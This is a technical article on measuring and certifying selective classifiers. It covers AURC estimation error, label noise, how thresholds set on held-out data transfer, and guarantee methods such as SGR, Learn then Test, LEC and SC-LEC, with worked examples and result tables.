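The gap in error-free coverage is harder to trust because it comes from a single list that pools the predictions of five separately trained and rescaled versions of each system. Swin-Tiny's AURC is 0.0072 on the pooled list, well above its average on the separate parts, while the ensemble's is 0.0020, slightly below its average. This suggests that Swin-Tiny's confidence values weren't comparable between versions, which may have pushed one version's mistake far up the list.

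The ensemble also missed 14 abnormal cells, compared with Swin-Tiny's 10. Neither AURC nor error-free coverage accounts for how much worse it is to miss an abnormal cell than to send a normal one for review. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that AURC can rank two systems in the opposite order from an area measure that weights errors by their severity.

### The sampling error of an area

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is less sensitive to a single error than coverage at a strict risk limit. Suppose the system with one error in its top 100 answers out of 1,000 reaches at most 10% coverage at 1% risk. If its correct answer at rank 50 were wrong instead, that coverage would fall below 5%, while AURC would rise by about 0.003.

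| Measure | Effect of one more error at rank 50 |
|---|---|
| Risk at 10% coverage | rises from 1% to 2% |
| Coverage at 1% risk | falls from 10% to at most 4.9% |
| AURC | rises by 0.003 |
| AUGRC | rises by 0.001 |

Coverage falls by more than half because the system now exceeds the ceiling at every point from its first error onward.

Zhou and colleagues showed that AURC computed on a test set is biased but converges to the true value, with an error that shrinks at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$ for $n$ test cases, slightly slower than the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the error followed this rate exactly, halving it from its value at 1,000 cases would take nearly 5,000 cases, compared with 4,000 at the usual rate. The rate doesn't give the size of the error on a particular test set, so an evaluator who wants an interval still needs the bootstrap or a similar method.

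Their analysis also shows where the trouble lies. The weight of an error in AURC depends on how the case would rank among all possible cases, and a test set gives only a rough idea of that for its most confident answers. The top answer out of 1,000 might belong to the top thousandth of all cases or to the top hundred-thousandth. If $\beta$ is the share of all cases that rank below a given one, the mean squared error of its estimated weight is roughly

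$$\frac{\beta}{n(1-\beta)+1}.$$

With 1,000 test cases, this is about 0.001 for a case in the middle of the ranking and 0.5 for one at the edge of the top thousandth. The estimated weights of the most confident cases are also too low on average, but this bias shrinks as the test set grows.

A small test set can make AURC very imprecise. In Albzour and Lam's study, each of the five parts of the data had about 183 images, and Swin-Tiny made about six errors on each. The standard deviation of its AURC across the parts was 0.0018, or 40% of the average.

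### Wrong labels

A larger test set reduces sampling error, but it doesn't remove the effect of wrong labels. Suppose a share $m$ of the labels is wrong, regardless of how confident the system is, and the system's true risk at some coverage is $r$. If wrong answers hardly ever happen to match wrong labels, the measured risk is about

$$r + m(1-r).$$

If $m = 0.5\%$, a system must keep its true risk to about 0.5% to pass a 1% ceiling. If $m = 2\%$, even a system that never errs would fail that ceiling at nearly every coverage, and a larger test would only make the failure look more certain. The same labels would hardly affect coverage at a 20% ceiling.

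On average, wrong labels of this kind raise AURC by about $m$ for a system that makes few errors, which matters little to the comparison if they raise a rival's AURC equally. But in a particular test set, a few of them may be among one system's most confident answers, where AURC gives them very large weights. The more confident a system is in a right answer that the label marks as wrong, the more that label raises its AURC.

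This may have happened in the CIFAR-10 case, where the most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled images. A strict error ceiling has the same weakness, since one bad label near the top of the confidence ranking can halve coverage, as the error at rank 50 did. AUGRC is less affected, because no error can count more than twice as much as an error at the average position.

At a strict setting, there are few errors to check by hand. At 1% risk and 10% coverage, a test of 1,000 questions has one error and a test of 100,000 has 100. Whitehead and colleagues checked their penalised answers by hand. But checking only the apparent errors can lower the measured risk and never raise it, because it misses wrong answers that a bad label marked as right. An evaluator who wants an unbiased figure also has to check a random sample of the answers counted as correct.

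## How far a threshold set on held-out data misses

Many published coverage figures, such as Whitehead and colleagues' 15.66% for CLIP-ViL at 1% risk, were computed with a test-set threshold, which the evaluator chooses using the labelled test questions. A deployed system needs a transferred threshold, which its developer sets on held-out cases, labelled or unlabelled, and then applies unchanged to new ones.

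A transferred threshold rarely hits its target exactly. Even if the held-out and new cases come from the same source, the held-out set is a sample, and another sample would have given a different threshold. (Changes in the data after deployment cause separate misses.)

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the developer wants the system to answer a share $c$ of cases. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, describe the usual method, which is to take a quantile of the held-out scores:

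1. Run the system on $n$ held-out cases and record the confidence scores.
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Use the score at rank $\lceil cn \rceil$ as the threshold.

If system A's 20 answers were the held-out set and its score at rank $k$ were $1 - 0.02k$, the threshold for 70% coverage would be the 14th score, 0.72. Setting this threshold doesn't require knowing which answers are right.

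Setting a threshold to meet an error ceiling $\lambda$ requires labels for the held-out answers. The developer ranks these answers by score, finds the largest $k$ for which the top $k$ have an error rate of at most $\lambda$, and uses the score at that rank as the threshold. An evaluator uses the same procedure to measure coverage at a target risk.

If no $k$ passes, the system has to abstain on everything. *LEC* (2025), a method for controlling the error rate of selective systems, uses this rule. For A and a 10% ceiling, the scan stops at rank 11 and gives a threshold of 0.78, based on one error in 11 answers. A system with a true error rate of 20% would make at most one error in 11 answers about a third of the time.

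### How far coverage strays

If no two cases have the same score, the coverage that a quantile threshold produces on future cases follows a beta distribution, whatever the predictor or the score. Its standard deviation is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}.$$

When a threshold is set for 80% coverage on 500 held-out cases, the standard deviation of the realised coverage is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/500}$, or 1.8 percentage points. For 95% of held-out samples of this size, the realised coverage will be between about 76.5% and 83.5%.

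| Held-out cases | Standard deviation of coverage | 95% range around an 80% target |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 4.0 points | ±7.8 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| 2,000 | 0.9 points | ±1.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | ±0.8 points |

Quadrupling the number of held-out cases halves how far the threshold misses its target. Rabanser and Papernot give the same rate for the noise from a finite validation set and recommend enlarging the set to reduce it.

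The clinic with 1,000 scans a day can do this easily. With 500 held-out scans and a 70% target, the standard deviation of the coverage is 2 points, so the threshold could easily send the radiologists 20 scans too many every day. Using ten days of unlabelled scans would reduce the standard deviation to about half a point. However much held-out data the clinic used, the number of scans above the threshold would still vary from day to day, with a standard deviation of about 14. Since the radiologists can read only 300 scans a day, the clinic should aim for a coverage somewhat above 70%.

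### Coverage misses in experiments

The held-out cases must also be new to the predictor. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) shows the effect of setting the threshold on training data instead. The paper introduces a neural network that learns to classify and abstain at the same time, for a coverage that the developer chooses before training. It compares this network on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary network that used softmax scores and a threshold set on its own training images.

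| Target coverage | Softmax, threshold from training images | SelectiveNet before adjustment |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 60.19% | 77.34% |
| 75% | 64.16% | 80.17% |
| 80% | 68.01% | 82.63% |
| 85% | 72.05% | 85.34% |
| 90% | 76.41% | 87.74% |
| 95% | 82.30% | 90.99% |

The softmax system missed by 12 points on average, always by answering on too few images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so sampling error can't explain a miss of this size. The likely reason is that the network was more confident about images it had trained on, which made the threshold too high for new ones. SelectiveNet missed by 3.6 points on average, in both directions.

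These misses can change which system looks better. At a true coverage of 80%, SelectiveNet had a lower risk than the softmax system, 0.86% versus 1.05%. Without an adjustment, a comparison labelled "80% coverage" would have compared the softmax system at 68% coverage with SelectiveNet at nearly 83%. The softmax system's risk was 0.42% at 70% coverage, so it would have looked better.

Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected the coverage with the quantile procedure, using a separate set of unlabelled images. They also showed that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the realised coverage will be within

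$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the target. (The paper prints the underlying bound without the minus sign in its exponent, but this range is correct.) For 500 cases and 95% probability, $\epsilon$ is 6.1 points, so the range is safe but wider than the 3.5 points from the beta distribution.

The adjustment adds little risk if it is small. A SelectiveNet trained for 80% coverage and adjusted to 85% had a risk of 1.42%, about the same as one trained for 85%. A larger adjustment can add more. At 70% coverage, a network trained for 90% had a risk of 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for one trained for 70%.

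Pugnana and Ruggieri (2023), in *A Model-Agnostic Heuristics for Selective Classification*, measured realised coverage on eight datasets at six target coverages from 75% to 99%. On three sets of census and credit records, whose test and training cases came from the same period, the quantile procedure missed the target by at most 0.7 percentage points. Four other datasets were split by date, so their misses, some of them around 10 points, partly reflect changes over time.

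On the eighth dataset, pictures of cats and dogs, the quantile procedure answered 82.2% of the images when the target was 75%, and SelectiveNet answered 85.5% when the target was 95%. With 2,000 held-out images for SelectiveNet, chance would rarely produce a miss of more than 1 point at that target, so something else must have caused the 9.5-point miss. Scores that cluster near 1 could explain the quantile procedure's overshoot, since a threshold admits all tied cases together, but not SelectiveNet's shortfall.

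Ties almost certainly also explain why a method called Self-Adaptive Training answered 99.2% of cases on one of the credit datasets at each of the coverage targets 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%. Four different quantiles gave the same coverage, which suggests that a large share of the cases had the same score, a problem that more held-out data would not fix.

Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, with 18 methods, 44 datasets and seven target coverages. They set aside 10% of each dataset for choosing the threshold, and counted how often coverage on resampled test sets was at or above the target, with various tolerances. On the two-class datasets, the methods reached the target between 40% and 57% of the time with no tolerance. The best method did so 89% of the time with a tolerance of one percentage point and 98%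 with two. On datasets with more classes, four methods always came within two points of the target.

With no tolerance, an unbiased procedure should have a success rate near 50%, because the realised coverage falls below the target about half the time. The success rate ignores coverage that is too high. SCross did best on datasets with more classes, reaching the target about 75% of the time, but this may only mean that it tends to answer too many cases, as it did on the cats and dogs in the 2023 paper. Answering too many cases is a problem for an operator who also has an error limit.

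Pugnana and colleagues conclude that coverage misses are generally small, with a few above 10 points. That seems right when the threshold is set on separate data from the same source. A developer who needs a particular coverage can mostly rely on the quantile procedure if the scores have few ties.

### Why a passing threshold may be a lucky one

Error ceilings are harder to meet. *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a paper on using language models as judges, treats the number of errors among $k$ answered cases as a binomial variable, like the number of heads in $k$ tosses of a biased coin. If a threshold admits 100 held-out cases and has a true risk of 6%, the chance of finding five or fewer errors is

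$$\sum_{e=0}^{5} \binom{100}{e}\, 0.06^e\, 0.94^{100-e} \approx 44\%.$$

A threshold with a true error rate above the 5% limit appears to meet that limit on held-out data 44% of the time. With 1,000 answered cases, the chance of this falls to about 10%.

The scan makes this worse because it tries many thresholds and keeps the most generous one that passes. Suppose the next two candidates admit 200 and 300 cases, also with a true risk of 6%. Each could also pass by luck, although the results are correlated because the larger groups contain the smaller ones. The probability that at least one candidate passes is 51% with the first two and 55% with all three. A scan that checks every rank tries many more candidates.

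Even when a system's true risk rises steadily with coverage, the threshold chosen on held-out data will usually have a true risk at or above the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 5% and the true risk is exactly 5% at the threshold that admits 100 held-out cases. Those cases contain five or fewer errors in 62% of draws, and the scan then chooses that threshold or a lower one. In the other 38%, it may still find a lower threshold that passes by luck. The true risk of the chosen threshold is therefore at or above 5% at least 62% of the time. With a 1% ceiling and the same number of answers, this figure is 74%.

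*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) suggests accepting a threshold only if every stricter one also passes, which rules out any threshold that passes after a stricter one has failed. In the example with three candidates, this brings the chance of choosing a bad threshold back down from 55% to 44%, but no lower, because the strictest candidate can still pass by luck.

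Putting an upper confidence limit on the risk at each threshold also helps, but choosing the threshold that allows the most answers among those with acceptable limits still favours thresholds whose measured risk is low by chance. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) therefore distinguishes this approach from limits that hold for all candidate thresholds at once. Methods such as *Learn then Test* (2021) provably correct for the search over thresholds.

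Skipping the scan and treating confidence scores as true probabilities can be far worse. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested this approach on language models that judge other models' answers. Over repeated random splits of the data, it never reached the target of 85% agreement with people on two of the four datasets. A scan would normally succeed in a fair share of splits, so this failure suggests badly calibrated scores rather than bad luck.

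### What a stricter ceiling costs in labels

For the same number of answers, lowering the error ceiling reduces the standard error of the measured error rate in percentage points but increases it relative to the ceiling.

| Ceiling | Standard error with 1,000 answers | As a share of the ceiling | Answers needed to reduce it to a tenth of the ceiling |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.31 points | 31% | 9,900 |
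| 5% | 0.69 points | 14% | 1,900 |
| 10% | 0.95 points | 9% | 900 |
| 20% | 1.26 points | 6% | 400 |

The last column counts only the cases that the system answers. If it can answer just 10% of cases at 1% risk, getting 9,900 answers requires a held-out set of 99,000 cases. The developer can score all of them without labels and then label only the most confident ones, down to somewhat below the likely threshold.

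Whitehead and colleagues tested how well thresholds transfer for one of their models, VisualBERT, by setting each threshold on about 22,000 held-out questions and applying it to the test questions. Each risk in the table is the target risk plus the difference they report, and each coverage is the largest coverage possible on the test set plus the difference they report.

| Score | Target risk | Realised risk | Realised coverage | Coverage with test-set threshold |
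|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax | 1% | 1.11% | 7.76% | 6.85% |
| Softmax | 5% | 4.80% | 29.66% | 30.34% |
| Softmax | 10% | 10.26% | 50.04% | 49.22% |
| Softmax | 20% | 19.85% | 78.99% | 79.33% |
| Selector | 1% | 1.22% | 13.46% | 10.67% |
| Selector | 5% | 5.26% | 33.96% | 33.07% |
| Selector | 10% | 10.22% | 51.24% | 50.50% |
| Selector | 20% | 19.83% | 79.24% | 79.60% |

The realised risk exceeded its target at five of the eight thresholds. It was never more than 0.26 points from the target, and Whitehead and colleagues conclude that the thresholds transfer reasonably well. The misses are about as large as chance would produce, since the standard errors for these numbers of answers are roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points.

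The conclusion is fair for a held-out set of this size, but less reassuring for a strict ceiling or a smaller set. At the 1% ceiling, the Selector's risk was 22% above the ceiling, and it answered about a quarter more questions than the ceiling allowed. With the softmax score, a developer with 500 labelled questions would have only about 34 answers at 1% risk, and the standard error of the estimated risk would be 1.7 points, which is larger than the ceiling.

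### Comparing systems that miss by different amounts

At the 1% target risk, the Selector answered 5.70 percentage points more of the questions than the softmax score did, but it also had a higher risk. When thresholds are chosen to hold both to 1% risk on the test set, the lead is 3.82 points. A third of the apparent advantage therefore came from the thresholds set on held-out data giving the two methods different risks.

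Realised risk and coverage together can sometimes settle the comparison. At the 10% and 20% targets, the Selector answered more questions at a slightly lower risk, so it was better on both measures. At 1% and 5%, it had higher coverage but also higher risk, so the choice depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

At the 1% target, the Selector's additional answers had an error rate of about 1.4%, so they were worth having unless an error is more than about 70 times as bad as a right answer is good. As in the risk figures, an answer that earns only partial credit counts as a partial error.

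A report on a transferred threshold should give the target, the realised risk and the realised coverage together. Reporting only "13.46% coverage at a 1% target" would hide that the system missed the target. The number of held-out answers above the threshold is also useful, because it helps readers estimate how large a miss could be due to chance. If the aim is to compare confidence scores rather than predict performance in use, the report can reasonably add coverage at a threshold chosen on the test set, as long as the label says so.

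A single split of the data gives only one sample of the threshold. Evaluators should repeat the split when they can, and report both the average realised risk and how often it exceeded the limit. The average can be exactly 5% even if half of the thresholds produced a risk above a 5% limit.

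## Thresholds that come with a guarantee

A threshold that meets a 5% error limit on held-out data often has a true risk above 5%, which is awkward for a company whose contract specifies that limit. One response is to count coverage at target risk only if the developer can certify the target, meaning prove a statistical statement about the risk on future cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv built this into their definition of the problem. For a target $r^*$ and a small failure probability $\delta$, they look for a selection rule with

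$$\Pr\{R > r^*\} < \delta,$$

where the probability is over draws of the held-out set, and only among such rules do they look for the highest coverage.

A threshold with a guarantee usually gives lower coverage than one chosen by a plain scan of the held-out data. How much lower depends on how many labels the developer has, how many thresholds they try and what kind of guarantee they want. The guarantees all assume that future cases come from the same source as the held-out ones.

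### An upper limit on an error rate

Suppose the developer fixes a threshold without looking at the held-out labels. The system then answers $k$ held-out cases and gets $e$ of them wrong. The exact upper limit on its true error rate is the $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{k}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{k-j} = \delta .$$

This is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper limit, and it is too low for at most a fraction $\delta$ of random draws of the held-out set. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that simpler formulas, such as Hoeffding's inequality, approximate it and give a looser limit.

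With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^k = \delta$, so the number of error-free answers needed to certify a ceiling $b$ is

$$k = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-b)},$$

rounded up. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. Certifying a 1% ceiling then takes 299 error-free answers, and certifying 5% takes 59. Each error raises the requirement:

| Errors among the answers | Answers needed to certify 1% | Answers needed to certify 5% |
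|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 299 | 59 |
| 1 | 473 | 93 |
| 2 | 628 | 124 |

A developer with 1,000 answers can certify a risk of at most 1% only if no more than 4 of them are wrong, a measured risk of 0.4%. With 10,000 answers, about 83 can be wrong. A system whose true risk is 0.9% meets the 1% ceiling, but its developer would need about 27,000 answers for an even chance of certifying that.

The clinic that needs 70% coverage has the easiest task. It can set its threshold from the scores of unlabelled scans, then label a separate sample to estimate the risk. Because it tests only one threshold, it doesn't have to correct for searching over several. If the system gets 100 of 700 answers wrong, the clinic can be 95% confident that the true risk is below roughly 17%.

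### Searching with SGR

The company with the error ceiling has to search for its threshold, and each threshold it tries is another chance to be fooled. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), limits the number of tries with a binary search:

1. Sort the $m$ held-out cases by confidence.
2. Take the score in the middle of the list as the threshold.
3. Count the answers and errors at that threshold and compute the upper limit on the risk, using $\delta/\lceil \log_2 m\rceil$ in place of $\delta$.
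4. If the limit is below the target, move halfway towards the less confident end of the remaining range. Otherwise, move halfway towards the more confident end.
5. After $\lceil \log_2 m\rceil$ steps, return the last threshold and its upper limit.

With 5,000 held-out cases, the search takes 13 steps, so each step gets a thirteenth of the error budget $\delta$. The algorithm as printed returns the last threshold even if that threshold failed the test, so the developer has to check that the returned limit is below the target.

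Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on CIFAR-10 with a network that was right on 93.54% of images. They used about 5,000 images to choose the thresholds and another 5,000 to test them, with $\delta = 0.001$. The last column below is our own calculation, which applies their formula to the held-out risks and coverages they report.

| Target risk | Held-out risk | Test risk | Test coverage | Reported upper limit | Upper limit from the formula |
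|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.79% | 0.92% | 78.56% | 0.99% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 1.60% | 1.49% | 84.66% | 1.99% | 2.5% |
| 3% | 2.60% | 2.61% | 89.66% | 2.98% | 3.6% |
| 4% | 3.62% | 3.80% | 93.18% | 3.99% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 4.54% | 4.86% | 95.96% | 4.91% | 5.8% |
| 6% | 5.26% | 5.72% | 97.84% | 6.00% | 6.6% |

The test risk is below the target in every row, and with a 1% target the system still answers almost 79% of the images. The certificates are less convincing. In the first row, the system answered about 3,911 held-out images and got about 31 wrong. If its true risk were 0.99%, it would make 31 or fewer errors about 12% of the time, so we can't rule out a higher risk with 99.9% confidence. The reported limits correspond to roughly 88% to 98% confidence for a single threshold. Either the calculation used a different $\delta$ or something else in the table is wrong. SGR as described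 would have rejected all six thresholds and chosen stricter ones, with lower coverage.

The test images also leave the true risk uncertain. The system made about 36 errors in 3,928 answers, a risk of 0.92%, which is compatible with a true risk between 0.6% and 1.3%.

### Thresholds chosen with the labels

SGR's proof also has a gap. The binomial limit holds for a threshold fixed without reference to the labels. The proof sketch applies it to each of the 13 thresholds and adds up the 13 chances of failure, as if every threshold had been fixed in advance. The starting threshold nearly meets this condition because it depends only on the scores. But each later threshold also depends on the labels, and by the last step the search could be at any of thousands of positions in the list.

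If the true risk never falls as coverage rises, the gap has little effect on the guarantee that a passing threshold meets the target. A threshold is safe if its true risk is at or below the target. When a safe threshold fails the test, the search moves to stricter thresholds, which are all safe too. So before the search wrongly accepts a threshold for the first time, it must have accepted every safe threshold and rejected every unsafe one it tested. The true risk curve determines that path in advance, apart from small effects of reading thresholds off the sample. The path contains at most 13 thresholds, which is the number the error budget covers.

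The argument fails when the true risk can fall as coverage rises, because some stricter thresholds may then be unsafe. It also supports only the conclusion that passing the target is meaningful, not that the returned upper limit is a valid estimate of the risk.

No correction appears to have been published, and later papers repeat the guarantee. Jürgens and colleagues, who used SGR to identify molecules, describe the binomial limit as valid "for a fixed threshold" and then restate SGR's guarantee for the threshold the search finds. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) restates the guarantee as a theorem and describes the search as running through the candidates from high to low confidence. If that means testing every candidate, splitting the budget 13 ways is no longer enough.

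A cautious developer could split the budget across all 5,000 positions instead. This is less expensive than it sounds, because the number of answers required grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests:

| How the developer uses a 5% error budget | Error-free answers to certify 1% | Error-free answers to certify 5% |
|---|---:|---:|
| One threshold | 299 | 59 |
| Split over 13 thresholds | 554 | 109 |
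| Split over 20 thresholds | 597 | 117 |
| Split over 5,000 thresholds | 1,146 | 225 |

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* avoids the problem by fixing the candidates before anyone looks at the labelled calibration data. The developer might take 20 thresholds from the scores of a separate set of cases. For each one, the hypothesis to reject is that its risk is above the ceiling $\alpha$. With right-or-wrong answers, the p-value is the chance of seeing so few errors if the risk were exactly $\alpha$:

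$$p_j = \Pr\{\text{Bin}(k_j, \alpha) \le e_j\},$$

where $k_j$ is the number of answers at candidate $j$ and $e_j$ is the number of errors. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe.

One way to allow for 20 tests is the Bonferroni correction, which accepts a threshold only if $p_j \le \delta/20$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every accepted threshold is then safe, so the developer can pick the one with the most coverage, even though that choice uses the same data.

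The other way is to test the thresholds in a fixed order, usually from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full $\delta$. To accept any unsafe threshold, the developer must first wrongly accept the earliest unsafe one on the list. That threshold doesn't depend on the held-out sample, so the chance of wrongly accepting it is at most $\delta$. This holds even if the true risk sometimes falls as coverage rises.

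Suppose the ceiling is 5% and a candidate makes 3 errors in 200 answers, which gives a p-value of 0.9%. This is too high for a Bonferroni correction with 20 candidates, which requires 0.25% or less, but it passes an ordered test at 5% if all the stricter candidates passed too.

The ordered test has the same weakness as measuring coverage at the first crossing of the ceiling, because one confident mistake can stop the search early. The search can also stop at the first candidate. For a 5% ceiling, that candidate fails if it has fewer than 59 answers, even if they are all right. *Learn then Test* therefore allows several starting points and divides the error budget among them.

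In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) use a similar search for question answering. They compute the Clopper-Pearson limit at each threshold and choose the loosest threshold where that limit, and the limit at every stricter threshold, is at or below the ceiling. They say this needs no correction for multiple tests because the risk "typically" doesn't fall as the threshold loosens.

*COIN*'s stopping rule justifies its guarantee better than the shape of the risk curve does. When the list of candidate thresholds is fixed in advance, the rule is the ordered test, which is valid whether or not the risk rises steadily. But taken literally, the rule can never accept any threshold, because the strictest ones admit too few answers to pass. The search therefore has to start at a looser threshold. The guarantee holds if the developer fixes that starting point beforehand, but a search that starts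 at the first threshold to pass has many opportunities to pass by luck and needs a correction.

### A promise about this threshold or about the average

SGR, *Learn then Test* and *COIN* all aim for a high-probability guarantee. With $\delta = 5\%$, at most one held-out draw in 20 leads to a threshold whose true risk is above the target. The guarantee doesn't limit how far the risk can exceed the target in that draw.

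A marginal guarantee is a promise about the average over held-out draws:

$$\frac{E[\text{error} \cdot \text{answered}]}{E[\text{answered}]} \le \alpha .$$

Here the expectations are taken over both the draw of the held-out set and the new case. Suppose half of the held-out draws lead to a threshold with a 2% risk and the other half to one with an 8% risk, at the same coverage. The marginal risk is 5%, so a marginal guarantee at 5% holds, but a high-probability guarantee at 5% fails because half of the draws give a threshold with a risk above 5%.

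Which guarantee a user needs depends on how many thresholds they are responsible for. The clinic will use one threshold for months, so an average over thresholds it might have had is of little use to it. A vendor that sets a separate threshold for each of 500 clinics, each with its own held-out data, could reasonably care about the error rate across all of them. The average gives more weight to draws of held-out data that lead to higher coverage, just as a clinic where the system answers more scans contributes more answers to the vendor's total.

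A marginal guarantee looks much cheaper. *LEC*, which aims for one, starts by rewriting the target without a ratio. As long as the system answers anything, selective risk is at most $\alpha$ exactly when

$$E[(\text{error} - \alpha)\cdot \text{answered}] \le 0 .$$

Each wrong answer adds $1-\alpha$ to this balance, each right answer subtracts $\alpha$ and an abstention leaves it alone. To allow for the new case, *LEC* requires the total over the held-out answers to be at most $-1$. With $e$ errors in $k$ answers, this means

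$$\frac{e+1}{k} \le \alpha,$$

so the developer adds one imaginary error and then applies the ceiling as usual. Among the thresholds that pass, *LEC* picks the one with the highest coverage. Without any errors, it takes 100 answers to pass at 1% and 20 to pass at 5%, about a third of what the binomial limit requires for a single fixed threshold.

### Why one imaginary error isn't enough

The imaginary error comes from conformal risk control, which gives marginal guarantees for losses that move in only one direction as the threshold changes. The developer picks the least strict setting at which the held-out losses, plus one worst-case loss for the new case, average at most $\alpha$. If a stricter setting never raises the loss on any case, this setting is at least as strict as the one the developer would choose knowing the new case's label. The new case's loss is therefore no higher than it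 would be under that other setting, which keeps the risk within $\alpha$.

Selective risk can rise or fall as the threshold loosens. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) defines the loss for each case as $\alpha$ if the system abstains, 0 if it answers correctly and 1 if it answers wrongly. Loosening the threshold to admit a case therefore lowers its loss if the answer is right and raises it if the answer is wrong. Conformal risk control can fail arbitrarily badly with such a loss.

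(Chow's error rate never falls as the system answers more, so a developer who is content with a ceiling on that quantity can use conformal risk control as it stands.)

*LEC* claims its marginal guarantee as a theorem, and the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Later that year, three of its researchers and several new collaborators published a counterexample. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, describe a system whose cases fall into four groups when ranked from most to least confident:

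| Share of cases | Answers | Selective risk if the system answers this group and all earlier ones |
|---:|---|---:|
| Top 10% | all right | 0% |
| Next 10% | all wrong | 50% |
| Next 40% | all right | 16.7% |
| Last 40% | all wrong | 50% |

With a 20% ceiling, coverages up to 12.5% and between 50% and 62.5% are safe. The developer applies *LEC*'s rule to 25 held-out cases. In 54% of draws no threshold passes, so the system abstains on every case. Averaged over all draws, it answers 26.0% of cases, and 20.8% of its answers are wrong.

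Wang and colleagues calculated this exactly by adding up all 3,276 ways 25 cases can fall into the four groups. A simulation with 500,000 held-out draws gave a consistent result, with a 99% interval of 20.5% to 21.1%. Sampling error therefore doesn't explain the violation. The cases also meet the theorem's assumptions, because they are independent draws from one source.

The mistake in the proof is to treat the held-out cases and the new case as interchangeable even after the developer chooses the threshold. The developer picks a threshold at which the held-out cases look good, without using the new case, so they are interchangeable only before that choice.

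The example disproves the theorem but doesn't show that *LEC* does much harm in practice, because the excess is only 0.8 points and Wang and colleagues found it after trying 33 combinations of distribution and sample size. On real questions, they compared *LEC*'s average risk with its target in 60 settings, covering three datasets, four language models and five targets. The risk exceeded the target in 21 settings, mostly by a small amount. The largest excess was on TriviaQA, where the models answered trivia questions without looking anything up. With a 5% target, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 2.6% of the questions and got 7.3% of those wrong. These figures come from repeated splits of a fixed set of questions, so they don't test the guarantee directly, but they suggest more caution when a strict target leaves few answers.

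### Paying for an unstable threshold

Angelopoulos's way of getting a guarantee for selective risk is to measure how far the threshold moves when one case is left out. If it hardly moves, the new case can't have made much difference and the risk on it should be close to the risk on the held-out cases. Let $K$ be the largest number of ranks by which the threshold shifts when any one of the $n+1$ cases is removed. The average loss then exceeds $\alpha$ by at most

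$$\beta = \frac{2\max\{\alpha,\,1-\alpha\}\,E[K]}{n+1}.$$

System A shows how unstable a threshold can be. With a 9.5% ceiling, a plain scan accepts the system's top 11 answers, one of which is wrong. Removing any right answer between ranks 5 and 11 raises the error rate among the remaining ten to 10%, so the scan then accepts only the top three. A system whose curve crosses the ceiling once, and steeply, would have a small $K$.

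Angelopoulos concludes that selective risk is at most $\alpha + \beta$. Wang and colleagues object that this doesn't follow from the limit on the average loss, which includes abstentions. Converting that limit to an error rate among answers requires dividing $\beta$ by coverage, so the limit is $\alpha + \beta/r$ for a system that answers a share $r$ of cases. For example, with 2,738 held-out cases, a 20% ceiling and an average $K$ of 5, $\beta$ is 0.3 points, so at 10% coverage the limit on selective risk would be almost 3 points above the ceiling. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) likewise treats Angelopoulos's result as a certificate for the average loss over all cases and proposes a different one for selective risk itself.

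The average $K$ is also unknown. Angelopoulos suggests estimating it with the bootstrap, but Wang and colleagues note that the estimate has no general finite-sample guarantee.

Their repair, SC-LEC, builds a reserve to pay for the instability. The developer splits the labelled data into two parts and uses the first to certify a safe starting threshold, the anchor. The reserve $\eta$ is a certified lower limit on

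$$\text{coverage} \times (\alpha - \text{selective risk})$$

at the anchor. An anchor with hardly any errors can still have a small reserve if it answers few cases.

The second part of the data decides how far the threshold can move past the anchor. In the more generous of the two versions, the developer looks at up to $h$ further held-out cases in order of confidence and picks the loosest threshold at which the error rate is within the ceiling. The number $h$ has to satisfy, apart from a small correction,

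$$(1-\alpha)\,h \le (n+1)\,\eta .$$

The chance that a new case falls in this extra stretch is at most $h/(n+1)$, and a wrong answer there counts for $1-\alpha$ against the reserve. The reserve is therefore large enough even if every extra answer is wrong. In one run with a 20% ceiling, the reserve was 0.0806 and the second part had 2,738 cases, which allowed 275 extra ranks.

The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data used to certify the anchor, the marginal risk is within the ceiling. This risk is an average over draws of the second part of the data, so the risk at an individual final threshold can still exceed the ceiling.

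### What certification costs

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, using open language models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell shows coverage with selective risk in brackets, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. *Learn then Test* used 20 candidates and a Bonferroni correction.

| Target | *LEC* | *Learn then Test* | *Learn then Test*, more labels | Certified anchor | SC-LEC |
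|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 65.75 (4.98) | 55.17 (3.18) | 58.60 (3.55) | 40.12 (1.63) | 40.18 (1.63) |
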